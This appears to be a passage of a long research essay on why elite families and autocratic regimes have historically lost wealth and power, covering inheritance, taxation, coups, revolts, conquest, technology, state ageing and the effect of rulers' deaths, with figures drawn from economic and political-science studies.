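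The results could be misleading if the families that left did especially well or badly. Barone and Mocetti therefore tried the pessimistic assumption that the missing families kept none of their advantage. The earnings elasticity fell from 0.04 to 0.016, and the evidence that it was above zero became weak. The persistence is probably real, but its size depends on how the missing families fared.

### Clark's higher estimate

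The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks families lose status more slowly than most studies suggest. According to Barone and Mocetti's summary of his work, he estimates the persistence of status between generations at around 0.8 and finds it fairly constant over the centuries, with estimates for England from as early as 1300. At that rate, an advantage halves about every three generations, and about 11% of it remains after ten.

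Clark's explanation is that families pass on an underlying status that earnings only partly reflect. A judge's daughter who becomes a badly paid archaeologist earns much less than her mother, but she may keep most of her mother's education and contacts and pass them on to her children. A study of only the mother and daughter would record a steep fall, much of which would turn out to be temporary if the study included the grandchildren.

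Suppose the correlation between parents and children is 0.8 for underlying status and 0.5 for earnings. The correlation in earnings across five generations is then about 0.2. Raising 0.5 to the fifth power would give only 0.03.

The main criticism of Clark is that he followed distinctive surnames that belonged mostly to elites or to disadvantaged groups. Raj Chetty and colleagues object that this measures how quickly ethnic or racial groups converge, and that individual families may move much faster. If employers discriminate against a minority, the average income of people with a typical minority surname can stay low for centuries even while many families rise and fall within the group. Later studies also failed to confirm some of Clark's predictions.

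The Florentine study is less open to this objection because it used ordinary surnames in one city with no explicit racial divisions. Still, Barone and Mocetti calculate that if Clark's explanation were right, underlying status in Florence would have persisted at a rate of 0.8 to 0.9. Clark's figure could be about right for Florence, although the other explanations also fit the data. Even at 0.8, an advantage that depends only on inheritance eventually shrinks to almost nothing, but this may take about 500 years.

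### Spending, taxes and bad investments

Even capable heirs can spend too much. Suppose a fortune earns 5% a year after tax while the economy grows by 2%. The family can spend 3% of its wealth each year and keep pace with the economy. If it spends 5%, the fortune stays the same size while the economy doubles in about 35 years, so the fortune halves relative to the economy. If higher taxes reduce the return to 3%, the family can spend only 1% a year if it wants to keep pace.

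Zucman (2014) reviews research on wealth and inheritance and shows that, in a wide range of economic models, the further the after-tax return on wealth exceeds the growth rate, the more concentrated a society's wealth becomes in the long run. Taxes can therefore slowly erode old fortunes even if no government sets out to ruin the rich.

Bad investments can shrink a fortune much faster. *Forbes* magazine has listed the 400 richest Americans every year since the early 1980s. In *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2016 working paper, later updated), Gomez found that fewer than 10% of the households on the 1983 list were still among the 400 in 2017. Their fortunes varied by about 27% a year (one standard deviation) for reasons specific to each household, roughly as much as if each had divided its money among only five unrelated companies.

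Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, separates the growth in the richest group's share of national wealth into three terms:

- **Within:** how much faster the people already in the group grow richer than the economy does.
- **Between:** the effect of people entering and leaving the group as their fortunes rise and fall.
- **Demography:** the effect of deaths, inheritance and population growth.

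Mark Zuckerberg's arrival on the *Forbes* list in 2008 is an example of the between term. He pushed out the poorest household on the list, so the group's total wealth rose by the difference between his fortune and theirs. When Elizabeth Holmes dropped off the list in 2016, the household in 401st place moved up to replace her, which also left the group richer than if she had stayed.

In the working paper, the top group's share grew by 3.9% a year from 1983. The within term contributed 1.9 points, the between term contributed 2.3, and demography subtracted 0.3. In the published paper, the between term accounts for half of the recent rise. So individual fortunes fell while wealth at the top became more concentrated, much as Pareto would have expected. People who entered the group also tended to own more innovative companies, with about twice as many patents as existing members' companies.

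Deaths had a smaller effect than the rise and fall of living people's fortunes. From 2010 to 2017, about 5.9% of the richest American households fell out of the top group each year while still alive, and only about 1.6% left through death, according to Gomez's (2023) *Supplement to "Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares"*. Deaths reduced the group's share of wealth by 0.9% a year, and heirs who inherited enough to join the group added back 0.3%.

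The effect of a death depends on how much of the fortune reaches the heirs. Under the formula in Gomez's working paper, if 1.5% of the richest households die each year and their heirs keep 60% of the money, deaths reduce the group's share of wealth by about 0.5% a year. If the heirs keep everything, deaths have no effect. Even if the state took everything, the reduction would be only about 1% a year.

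These figures exaggerate how far the rich fall. A household that drops out of the top few hundred is usually still very rich, and may own newspapers and fund politicians. Gomez notes that about 70% of the households that dropped out of his top group stayed on the *Forbes* list of 400, because his group was smaller than the list for most of the period.

Displacement also seems to be slowing. The working paper's estimate of its contribution fell from 3.0% a year between 1983 and 1993 to 1.4% between 2005 and 2016. Gomez attributes half of the fall to less volatile fortunes and half to rising inequality, which means newcomers have to become much richer to catch up with those at the top. In the supplement, the between term for China was three times as large as for the United States, partly because fortunes were more volatile and partly because wealth was initially less concentrated.

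### Confiscation, killing and Scheidel's thesis

A government can quickly remove wealth that regression to the mean would take centuries to erode, by seizing land, nationalising factories or cancelling the legal right on which a fortune depends. The United States cancelled the legal right to own people when it abolished slavery in 1865. Slaveholders lost all the wealth they had claimed in human beings, though most planters kept their land.

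Confiscation rarely takes all of a family's advantages. A landlord's daughter can still read, knows how to run a business and has cousins in the city. She may well do better than her neighbours once the authorities stop punishing her for her ancestry. Research on migrants, who often leave property behind, suggests that such advantages can survive major disruption. Barone and Mocetti cite a finding that the earnings of second-generation Americans depend strongly on their parents' economic circumstances in the country the parents left.

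Some elite families lost their position because so many of their members were killed. The great clans of Tang China had supplied high officials for centuries. They had outlasted several dynasties because new emperors needed educated officials and kept appointing them. In the late ninth century rebels captured the capital, where many of the leading families lived, and the massacres and civil wars of that period killed so many clan members at once that the old aristocracy did not survive.

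The historian Walter Scheidel argues that violent shocks caused most of the reduction in economic inequality in history. He names mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. Mass warfare destroys property and gives governments a reason to tax the rich heavily. Revolutionaries confiscate estates, and when a state collapses, its elite loses the offices and courts that protected its income. When plague kills a third of the workers, the survivors can demand higher wages, and landowners struggle to find tenants.

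Evidence from the twentieth century gives Scheidel some support. Zucman describes wealth inequality and inherited wealth as high until the First World War, sharply lower after the shocks of the world wars, and rising again towards the end of the century. This pattern suggests that peace allowed fortunes to recover.

A main criticism of Scheidel is that he credits violence with changes that peaceful politics could also have produced. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still became much more equal during the twentieth century, as its governments raised taxes and expanded schooling and welfare. A defender of Scheidel can reply that war and revolution abroad frightened Swedish elites into concessions. That may be true, but if fear of violence counts as violence, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the thesis.

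Scheidel may be right that only great shocks can narrow the gap between rich and poor by much, but his thesis does not explain the fall of particular families. A plague can halve the rents of every landlord in a country and leave the same families on top. Families can also rise and fall without a great shock, even while inequality grows. Barone and Mocetti cite evidence that inequality in the Florentine state rose between the late fourteenth and late eighteenth centuries. Over the longer period they studied, the families that had been rich in 1427 lost nearly all of their lead.

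### Which causes need death

| Cause of decline | Would it still affect owners who never died? |
|---|---|
| No heirs | No, because they would never need an heir |
| Division among heirs | Only if they gave property away during their lives |
| Less able or less interested descendants | No, unless they handed over control, though their own abilities could fade |
| Overspending and bad investment | Yes |
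| Taxation | Yes for taxes on income, property and wealth, but not for taxes on estates |
| Confiscation | Yes |
| Killing | Yes, unless they could also protect themselves from violence |

In peaceful times, the first three causes most reliably erode a family's wealth and rank, and they depend on one generation replacing another. Families can already defend against them to some extent by adopting heirs, putting property in trusts or paying professionals to manage it, and a very capable AI might manage it better than any of these professionals. Without such help, a family must produce competent heirs in every generation, and a single failure can undo the work of several.

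An owner who never died would still have to survive the market. Large swings do lasting damage to a fortune, because a 27% loss followed by a 27% gain leaves it about 7% smaller than before. Gomez gives a formula for how long a household that never dies can expect to stay above a fixed level of wealth, measured relative to the economy:

expected years = ln(*w*/*q*) / (*ν*²/2 − *µ*)

Here *w*/*q* is the household's wealth divided by the threshold, *ν* is the yearly volatility of its fortune, and *µ* is how much faster the fortune grows than the economy on average. Volatility of 27% and growth 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the economy are in line with the figures for the *Forbes* list. At those rates, a household with twice the threshold wealth can expect to fall below the threshold in about 40 years.

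If the household spread its investments more widely and reduced volatility to 15% without lowering its average growth, it would have about a 38% chance of never falling below the threshold, and the formula would no longer give a finite answer. Real markets are less predictable, and the threshold for the *Forbes* list has risen faster than the economy. But the example shows that an owner who never died would not need extraordinary talent to stay rich. As long as nobody took the money, avoiding large risks and earning slightly more than the growth rate might be enough.

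Whether anyone takes an elite family's wealth depends on politics. A family that controls the government can exempt itself from taxes, keep competitors out of its markets and command the soldiers who would otherwise seize its estates. Its wealth is then about as secure as its control of the government.

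## How regimes lost power: defection, revolt, conquest and new technology

In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman group the causes of past governments losing power under four headings: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete, and several causes often worked together. They list the causes because past instability is weak evidence about the future if those causes could disappear.

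Rulers die whatever anyone else does, but the other three causes work only under certain conditions. Internal rebellion takes two forms. Essential supporters, such as the army or the security forces, may launch a coup or stand aside while someone else does. Rebels can also win even though the regime's supporters fight them throughout.

### The people a ruler has to keep loyal

Every ruler so far has needed other people to guard the palace, collect taxes and arrest opponents. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to a figure cited in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). Any of these people might stop working for the ruler or start working for a rival.

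In 2003, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other political scientists published selectorate theory, a general account of government based on this dependence. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose backing the leader needs to stay in power. Both groups are large in a democracy and small in a monarchy. In a one-party state, millions may have a formal say, but the leader needs the backing of only a few of them.

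A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as salaries, contracts or permission to take bribes, which only the recipients enjoy. He can also provide public goods, such as roads and honest courts, which benefit everyone. How much he has to provide depends on what a challenger could offer.

Suppose a ruler collects 100 million coins a year and needs 100 supporters from a pool of 1,000 officers and officials. A challenger who also needs 100 supporters can promise them all of the first year's revenue, or 1 million coins each. But once he is in power he can choose any 100 people from the pool, so each person who helps him has only a one in ten chance of a lasting place among his supporters.

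Supporters look ten years ahead and expect the challenger to pay his lasting coalition the same yearly salary, *x*, as the present ruler pays. Staying loyal is worth 10*x*. Defecting is worth 1 million plus a one in ten chance of nine more years' salary, or 0.9*x*. The ruler keeps his supporters if he pays each of them about 110,000 coins a year, which costs him 11 million in total and leaves 89 million to spend as he likes.

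| Supporters needed | Size of the pool | Challenger's first-year offer to each | Yearly pay needed to keep each one | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 100 | 200 | 1 million | 182,000 | 18 million |
| 500 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 36,000 | 18 million |

With a pool of only 200, a defector has a 50% chance of a lasting place under the challenger, so the leader must pay more for loyalty. A dictator may therefore gain from a huge ruling party in which almost any member could replace any other. As Geddes and colleagues summarise the theory, a leader whose coalition is small compared with the selectorate can pay his supporters less, and they will still be more loyal.

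A ruler who needs 500 supporters has more reason to govern well than one who needs 100. Suppose a road would cost 10 million coins and be worth 40,000 to each person in the country. If the ruler divided the money among 100 supporters instead, each would receive 100,000 and prefer the cash. Among 500 supporters, it would come to only 20,000 each, and they would prefer the road. The rest of the country would benefit from the road too, even though the ruler doesn't need their support.

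Supporters defect when they stop believing they will be paid in the future. Suppose the ruler with 100 supporters and a pool of 1,000 falls ill, and his supporters expect only two more years of pay before they have to take their one-in-ten chance with a successor. To stop them leaving early, he would have to pay each of them about 506,000 coins a year (in total, about half of all revenue). Purges can backfire for a similar reason. An officer who expects the ruler to arrest him next year has little to lose by joining a plot this year.

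Geddes and colleagues agree with this theory that the group whose support a dictator needs is central to understanding autocracy, but they think its size matters less than the interests it represents and how far it can restrain him. A military junta and a strongman might depend on equally small groups drawn from equally large pools, but only the junta's generals can overrule their leader.

Geddes and colleagues also point out that the original model can't explain regime change, because it treats the sizes of the two groups as fixed. Smith (2022) helped test an extended version in which leaders make their governments more or less accountable depending on how likely they think a popular revolt or a coup is.

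### How autocrats lose office

Svolik (2012) argues that every dictator faces two conflicts, one with the masses he rules and one with the elites who help him rule. For most of the period since the Second World War, the elites were more dangerous. Between 1950 and 2012, coups by the military or other insiders removed about a third of the autocrats who fell, while nonviolent mass protests removed about 7%.

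Revolts later accounted for a larger share of autocrats' exits, and coups for a smaller one. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports an extension of Svolik's data to 2012, which counts an exit as a revolt if mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots brought it about. The share of autocrats who fell to revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, and was a quarter from 2010 to 2012, the years of the Arab Spring. Coups accounted for as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s, but later for less than 10%.

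Revolts make up a larger share of exits partly because coups became rarer. Suppose that 50 of every 100 exits are coups and 4 are revolts. If coups fall to a tenth of all exits and nothing else changes, the same 4 revolts make up about 7% of the new total. The reported share is higher than that, so revolts probably also became more common relative to other non-coup exits.

Coups declined partly because fewer soldiers were in government. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% later, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. They also think Western powers' changed priorities after the Cold War helped reduce coups.

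Whole regimes often end violently, according to data from Geddes and colleagues. Of the regimes that fell, coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions ended more than 80% of the personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, and more than 60% of the dominant-party ones. Military regimes were more likely to give up power through an election or a rule change they had agreed to.

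The fate of leaders after they lose power may help explain the difference. Among personalist dictators who lost power, 69% went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed by their opponents, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. A dictator who expects to die if he loses power has little reason to negotiate. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that fell without it. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between these countries.

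### When soldiers refuse to fire

Many protests succeed only because insiders abandon the ruler, so the division between coups and revolts can be misleading. In February 1917, strikes and bread shortages brought huge crowds onto the streets of Petrograd, then the Russian capital. Troops, including soldiers of the Volynsky regiment, obeyed Tsar Nicholas II's command to restore order and shot dozens of people. The next morning the Volynsky soldiers refused to go out again, killed their commander and went to persuade neighbouring regiments to join them.

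By nightfall tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides. The generals at the front, who might have sent more troops, then advised Nicholas to abdicate, and he did so three days after the mutiny began.

Whether a conscript obeyed orders depended much more on what he expected other soldiers to do than on his pay, which was almost nothing. A soldier who refused alone could face a firing squad, but once most of the garrison had refused, obeying could be more dangerous than refusing.

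A regime can look secure until the day it falls, because soldiers' willingness to disobey can depend on how many others already have. In a hypothetical army of 100 regiments, one will refuse to fire on a crowd whatever the others do, another will refuse if at least one has already done so, a third if at least two have, and so on. If the ruler orders them to fire, all 100 will refuse. But if the ruler happens to have sent the most rebellious regiment to a distant province, none of the other 99 will refuse first, so they will all obey. An outside observer would find it very hard to tell the two situations apart in advance.

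Popular protest has also become less reliable at causing such a collapse. In *Only a Moment in Time*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) examined campaigns of at least 1,000 people from 1900 to 2019, letting the estimated effect of mass mobilisation vary over time. Mobilisation made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but they detected no effect before or after.

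For most of the twentieth century, mobilisation made leaders more likely to lose office, even when democracy did not follow. Dahl and colleagues find that this link also faded and was no longer distinguishable from zero after 2010. The link between mobilisation and coup attempts had weakened earlier, in the 1990s. They infer that rulers now seem less vulnerable to elite defections when crowds gather.

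The researchers don't know why the effect of large protests changed. The changes did not match differences in where the protests took place, what the movements were like or how much repression they met. The researchers suggest studying the incentives of rulers and elites and changes in international politics. Their data cover only about nine years after 2010, so the effect may have shrunk without disappearing. Still, the evidence gives little support to the idea that a large enough crowd will always threaten a ruler's hold on power.

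Rebels can also defeat an army that stays loyal, but they usually need an army of their own. Some of Muammar Gaddafi's troops deserted him in 2011, but his best units fought on for months. Libyan rebels beat them with the help of NATO air strikes, so his fall involved foreign intervention as well as revolt.

### Taxpayers and workers

People outside the winning coalition can have power over a ruler who needs their money or labour. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but he had to call it again in 1640 to pay for a war against the Scots. Because he needed money, Parliament was able to abolish several of his taxes and stop him dissolving it without its consent.

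Workers can apply similar pressure by going on strike. In April 1893 Belgium's parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and workers responded with a general strike. Within days parliament accepted the reform, but gave extra votes to men with property or education.

The financial pressure a general strike puts on a ruler depends on where his income comes from. A strike is ruinous for a ruler who gets 90% of his income from taxes on ordinary work and trade, but one who gets 90% from oil may lose only a tenth, provided the oil workers keep working. Iran's oil workers went on strike in late 1978, cutting off much of the Shah's income shortly before the revolution removed him.

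The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson emphasise a different threat, revolution, in explaining why European elites extended the vote to poorer people in the nineteenth century. They begin by asking why a frightened elite would give the poor the vote when it could give them money instead, which might cost it much less in the long run.

Suppose a revolution would be worth 20 coins a year to the workers, after allowing for the damage it would do. They can organise a serious revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can afford to give them at most 60 coins in such a year, and has no reason to give them anything in the nine quiet years. Without a revolution, the workers would therefore average at most 6 coins a year, so they do better to revolt while they have the chance.

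The elite would promise 20 coins every year to prevent this, but the workers wouldn't believe them, because the elite could break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving workers the vote solves this problem by letting them choose the government that sets taxes in quiet years too.

This reasoning implies that a permanent threat of revolt may produce less democracy than an occasional one. If the workers could organise a revolt every year, the elite would have to pay them 20 coins every year and could keep its monopoly on power.

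The elite can also choose repression over reform. If an army would crush any revolt for 15 coins a year, the elite would rather pay the army than give the workers 20. The workers' bargaining power then depends on whether the soldiers would obey.

The account fits the British Reform Act of 1832 well. Riots had broken out in several cities, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, defended the Act as a way to avoid revolution. Dahl and colleagues also cite research showing that large protests and a risk of revolution often come before autocratic governments reform.

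A main objection is that elites often extended the vote when they had little reason to fear revolution. Britain's second Reform Act, in 1867, gave the vote to many urban working men. The Conservatives had recently helped defeat a more modest Liberal bill, but Benjamin Disraeli then accepted amendments to his own bill that gave the vote to more and more people, partly to outmanoeuvre his opponents and keep his party in office. Competition within the elite explains much of the reform. New Zealand's decision in 1893 to let women vote is even harder to explain as a response to the threat of revolution.

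The threat of revolution probably explains some extensions of the vote but not others. Acemoglu and Robinson's defenders can point to the large demonstrations of 1866, when protesters broke down the railings of Hyde Park in London. But nearly every reform follows some unrest, and historians can't measure how frightened politicians were in private.

The threat also depends on whether people can act together. According to Wikipedia's *Regime change in autocracies*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that scattered farming populations are less able to sustain coordinated protest. Factories and cities made workers more productive but also more dangerous to rulers.

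A ruler may make concessions even to people whose labour he doesn't need. In the 1970s Oman faced a communist insurgency and used its oil revenue to expand public services quickly, which helped weaken support for the rebels. The insurgency gave the government a reason to spend the money on its subjects. A selfish ruler would have no such reason if ordinary people became both unnecessary to the economy and unable to rebel.

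### Conquest and richer rivals

A regime that controls its own population can still lose a war. The Aztec empire had lasted for about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Those allies included peoples whom the Aztecs had fought or forced to pay tribute, and the invasion gave them a new opportunity to overthrow the empire. Nazi Germany, which Hitler claimed would last a thousand years, was defeated after twelve.

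Outright conquest has been much rarer since 1945. Geddes and colleagues identify only three autocracies that fell to foreign occupation between 1946 and 2010, in the Dominican Republic, Afghanistan and Iraq. They separately count cases in which foreign troops joined domestic rebels. But the threat of conquest can affect even a government that is never invaded, because the government has to maintain an army, raise taxes and keep up with its neighbours' weapons. It therefore depends on soldiers and taxpayers, who can demand something in return.

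A foreign country can also weaken a regime by being a better place to live. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. The party had promised that communism would overtake capitalism, so the comparison undermined its justification for ruling.

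Pressure from a richer neighbour does not always change a regime. North Korea's ruling family has kept power for decades even though South Korea, across the border, is much richer. The government keeps most citizens from seeing the contrast, and officials who know about it may expect to lose everything if the two countries unite. A rich neighbour threatens a regime mainly when people who could change the regime learn about the neighbour and expect to gain by following its example.

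### New technology

Japan shows how outside pressure and new technology can work together. Finnveden and colleagues describe a period of isolation in which the Japanese almost completely suppressed the use of guns. Some historians think this account is exaggerated, since local lords kept arsenals and farmers used guns against animals. Japan's rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, could safely neglect new weapons while no foreign power threatened them and no local lord could buy better ones.

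In 1853 an American fleet that included steam-powered warships arrived to demand access to Japanese ports. Japan's government, the shogunate, began to rearm, and so did some of the lords. In 1868 forces from Satsuma and Choshu, two powerful domains in the south-west, overthrew the shogunate with the help of modern rifles. The fleet's arrival had exposed the shogunate's weakness and started an arms race between it and its domestic rivals.

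Technology can also change which beliefs spread. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the printing press, which played a significant role in the rise of Protestantism, according to research they cite. The Czech priest Jan Hus attacked corruption in the Church a century before Martin Luther. A Church council had him burned in 1415, and his movement remained largely in Bohemia. After 1517, printers copied Luther's pamphlets in town after town, faster than the authorities could find and destroy them.

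Luther also had a powerful protector in the ruler of Saxony, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the press. The Catholic Church learned to print its own books and ban those of its opponents, but it had lost much of northern Europe by the time these measures took full effect.

A new technology can change a society's values without anyone campaigning for the change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that agriculture did this by letting larger groups live close together. Hierarchy was more useful in these groups than in small foraging bands, so people probably came to accept it more readily. Useful values can spread across a region if the groups that hold them grow faster or if neighbouring groups copy them.

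New technology can strengthen a regime as well as weaken it. Heavy cannon helped kings break the castle walls of rebellious nobles, and few nobles could afford their own. The internet helped protesters organise in the early 2010s, but Frantz and colleagues find that dictatorships have since used digital tools to lower their risk of protest.

The effect of new technology also depends on how evenly matched the two sides were beforehand. If a ruler and his opponents have 50 soldiers each, a weapon that makes every soldier twice as effective is decisive for whichever side gets it first. If the ruler has 99 soldiers and his opponents have one, the opponents would win only if the weapon made their soldier more than 99 times as effective and the ruler failed to copy it. Finnveden and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a sufficiently dominant coalition would have little to fear from new technology,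 even if invention continued.

### Whether states weaken with age

An invasion, coup or invention that destroys one state may leave another standing. To investigate one possible reason, Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied whether states become more fragile as they get older. They analyzed hundreds of premodern states using survival analysis, a method that biologists use to study the risk of death and engineers use to study mechanical failure. It compares the risk of a state ending at different ages, which can show whether states grow weaker over time or older states have simply had more years in which disaster could strike.

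Researchers found that a state's yearly risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off at a high level. By comparison, a person's risk of dying doubles every six to seven years, and few people live past 100, according to Washington State University, where one of the researchers works. A few states lasted much longer than two centuries. They may not have had any special means of lasting, since a few long survivals are to be expected even at a constant yearly risk.

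Scheffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in Europe, the Americas and China. Chinese dynasties, however, seem to have lasted at most about 300 years, while the levelling-off allowed very long survival elsewhere.

Differences between states can't by themselves explain the rise in risk, because the early loss of fragile states would make the average risk fall, as it did in the hypothetical group of 1,000 rulers. The rise therefore suggests that something wears states down. The levelling-off could mean either that old states stop getting weaker or that the ones that remain were sturdier all along.

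Missing records could make the rise in risk look steeper than it was. A kingdom that collapsed after five years was less likely to leave inscriptions, coins or chronicles than one that lasted for a century. If historians have overlooked many short-lived states, young states were more fragile than they appear in the data.

The researchers propose several mechanisms that could weaken a state over time. Some of these, including environmental problems, still operate today, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Marten Scheffer, the lead author, does not expect modern societies to be immune, and told the University of Exeter that perceived unfairness and scarcity, made worse by extreme weather, may still cause discontent and violence. But modern states have central banks, vaccines and grain imports, which premodern states lacked, so the 200-year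 timescale may not apply to them.

According to the Exeter account, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. Counting such a society as one long-lived state may therefore hide much turnover among its rulers and changes in its values. Its survival is not evidence that the same family, faction or ideology could have stayed in power for as long.

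### What each cause needs

Defection is possible only when a regime's supporters are able to refuse orders. A soldier can bargain with a ruler, openly or silently, because the ruler can't be sure that he will fire when ordered. Machines that always obeyed would have no such bargaining power. If the army stays loyal, opponents who revolt must be able to organise and obtain enough force to defeat it.

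Strikes and tax revolts work only when ordinary people have valuable labour or control some other source of income. Conquest requires a rival with an army, and people can be drawn to a better system only if they can see a rival that has one. A world government would have no foreign rivals, though parts of it might still break away. Technological upheaval requires further invention and a group outside the ruling coalition strong enough to exploit it.

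A regime that removes one of these threats is still exposed to the others. Hitler survived a plot by his own officers in July 1944 and never faced a mass uprising by the German population, but foreign armies destroyed his regime less than a year after the plot.

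## The death of rulers, and what life extension would change

Every ruler who survives coups, revolts and invasions eventually dies, and sometimes his regime ends with him. Ahmed Sékou Touré had led Guinea since independence when he died during emergency heart surgery in 1984. Before his party could settle on a successor, the army seized power, disbanded the party and abolished the constitution. In Uzbekistan, the political system stayed as it was after Islam Karimov died in 2016, having ruled for about 25 years. The constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over, but power passed smoothly to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev.

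### How often regimes survive a death

Uzbekistan is the more typical case. For *When Dictators Die*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* that 87% of the regimes were still in place a year later and 76% after five years. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43% of regimes lasted another year and 32% lasted five. (Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, a repost of an earlier opinion piece by the same researchers, gives a survival rate of 92% for 79 deaths up to 2014, so the exact figure depends on how they counted.)

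Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. A revolution that topples a ruler usually topples his regime too, so it counts as both the ruler's exit and the regime's collapse. Coups occurred in 6% of the years when a ruler died and 32% of the years when one left some other way, but the second figure presumably includes the coups that removed those rulers.

A fairer comparison is between the year after a ruler's death and a year in which nothing happens to the ruler, and a rough version can be made from the published figures. About 13% of the regimes collapsed within a year of the death. Of those that survived, about 13% collapsed over the next four years, or a little over 3% a year. A regime was therefore about four times as likely to collapse in the first year as in a later one. That estimate depends on only about ten early collapses, but it suggests that a ruler's death endangers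 a regime, even though most survive it.

About 4% of the rulers' deaths led to democracy within a year, compared with about 26% of other exits from office. Even when a death brought down the regime, another autocracy replaced it 70% of the time.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this stability to the incentives of the people left behind. The dead ruler's ministers and generals already have the best jobs in the country and could lose everything in a fight over the succession. They are better off quickly agreeing on someone who will let them keep their privileges. A strong party or a royal family makes this easier by giving them a place to bargain or a rule to follow. When the leader died, 6% of regimes with such institutions collapsed, compared with 22% of highly personalised ones.

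The same people can stop a new ruler from changing much. Bashar al-Assad released political prisoners and loosened control of the press soon after he inherited power in Syria in 2000. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, powerful figures from his father's regime then blocked further reform. But a death can have effects that a five-year window misses. When Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast died in 1993, the struggle to succeed him encouraged a divisive nationalism, and civil war broke out nine years later.

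### Rulers who last long enough to die in office

Autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. Many of those who died in office had used that time to buy off the army, build a party and get rid of rivals. Their regimes might have survived almost any shock, so figures on regime survival after a ruler's death may make death look less disruptive than it is.

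In a hypothetical group of 200 autocrats, half rule strong regimes and half rule weak ones. Each has a 3% chance of dying naturally in any year. Rivals also have a 2% chance each year of removing the ruler of a strong regime, and a 15% chance of removing the ruler of a weak one. Eventually 60 of the rulers of strong regimes die in office, but only about 17 of the others do. If strong regimes survive 95% of these deaths and weak ones survive 60%, the overall survival rate is 87%, the same as in the real data. If equal numbers of rulers had died in office in the two kinds of regime, the rate would have been about 78%.

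This selection problem matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if a randomly chosen dictator died, but less for judging life extension. A cure for ageing would prevent the natural deaths of rulers who had lasted long enough to die in office, and those are the deaths that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied.

The chance of regime change when any one ruler dies looks small, but it recurs with each ruler's death for as long as the regime lasts. If a regime has an 87% chance of surviving each death, it has only about a 25% chance of surviving ten of them. A ruler who never died would remove all ten of these opportunities for regime change.

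### What can change while the regime survives

The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union throughout its existence, but life there changed a great deal from one leader to the next. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) points to a cycle in which Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's repression, Brezhnev tightened it again and Gorbachev relaxed it once more. Two of these three changes followed deaths. Khrushchev rose to power after Stalin died in 1953, and Gorbachev took over in 1985 after three elderly leaders had died in less than three years. Brezhnev, however, came to power in a palace coup, so the Soviet system could also change direction without a leader's death.

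Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression generally eases in the five years after an autocrat leaves, and eases most when he had ruled for at least 20 years. They caution that this may only be a return to normal, because repression tends to increase towards the end of a long reign.

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) used deaths to test whether individual leaders affect economic growth. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is better evidence that the leader mattered than a simple comparison of growth under different leaders. That comparison would be misleading because a recession can bring down a government. They found 57 leaders with enough data who had died of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with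 average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.

If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than at other times. In fact the changes were larger, with a variance about 31% above normal. Jones and Olken convert this into an estimate of how much leaders matter:

effect of leader quality = *σ* × √((*J* − 1)/*T*)

Here *σ* is the normal yearly variation in growth (about 6 percentage points), *J* is the ratio of the variance around deaths to the normal variance (about 1.31), and *T* is the number of years on each side of a death (five). With these values, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. The formula assumes that successive leaders are no more alike than two chosen at random. If they are more alike, the true effect is larger.

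The estimate was 2.1 points for autocrats, and Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after he died in 1976. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Across all 57 deaths, however, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because gains in some countries offset losses in others.

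The contrast between autocrats and democrats may not be real. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, report that when other researchers repeated the analysis with a revised version of the same growth data, democratic leaders had an effect on growth and autocrats did not. Their own method also gave different answers with different data sets. In a later version of the paper, they found that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect on growth.

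Jones and Olken's subgroup results raise doubts too. Among autocracies, they found that leaders had strong effects where there were no political parties and none where there were parties. But Mao and Machel, their own best examples, both led ruling parties. With so few deaths in each subgroup, it's hard to know which results to trust. It's safer to conclude that leaders sometimes matter than to say where they matter most.

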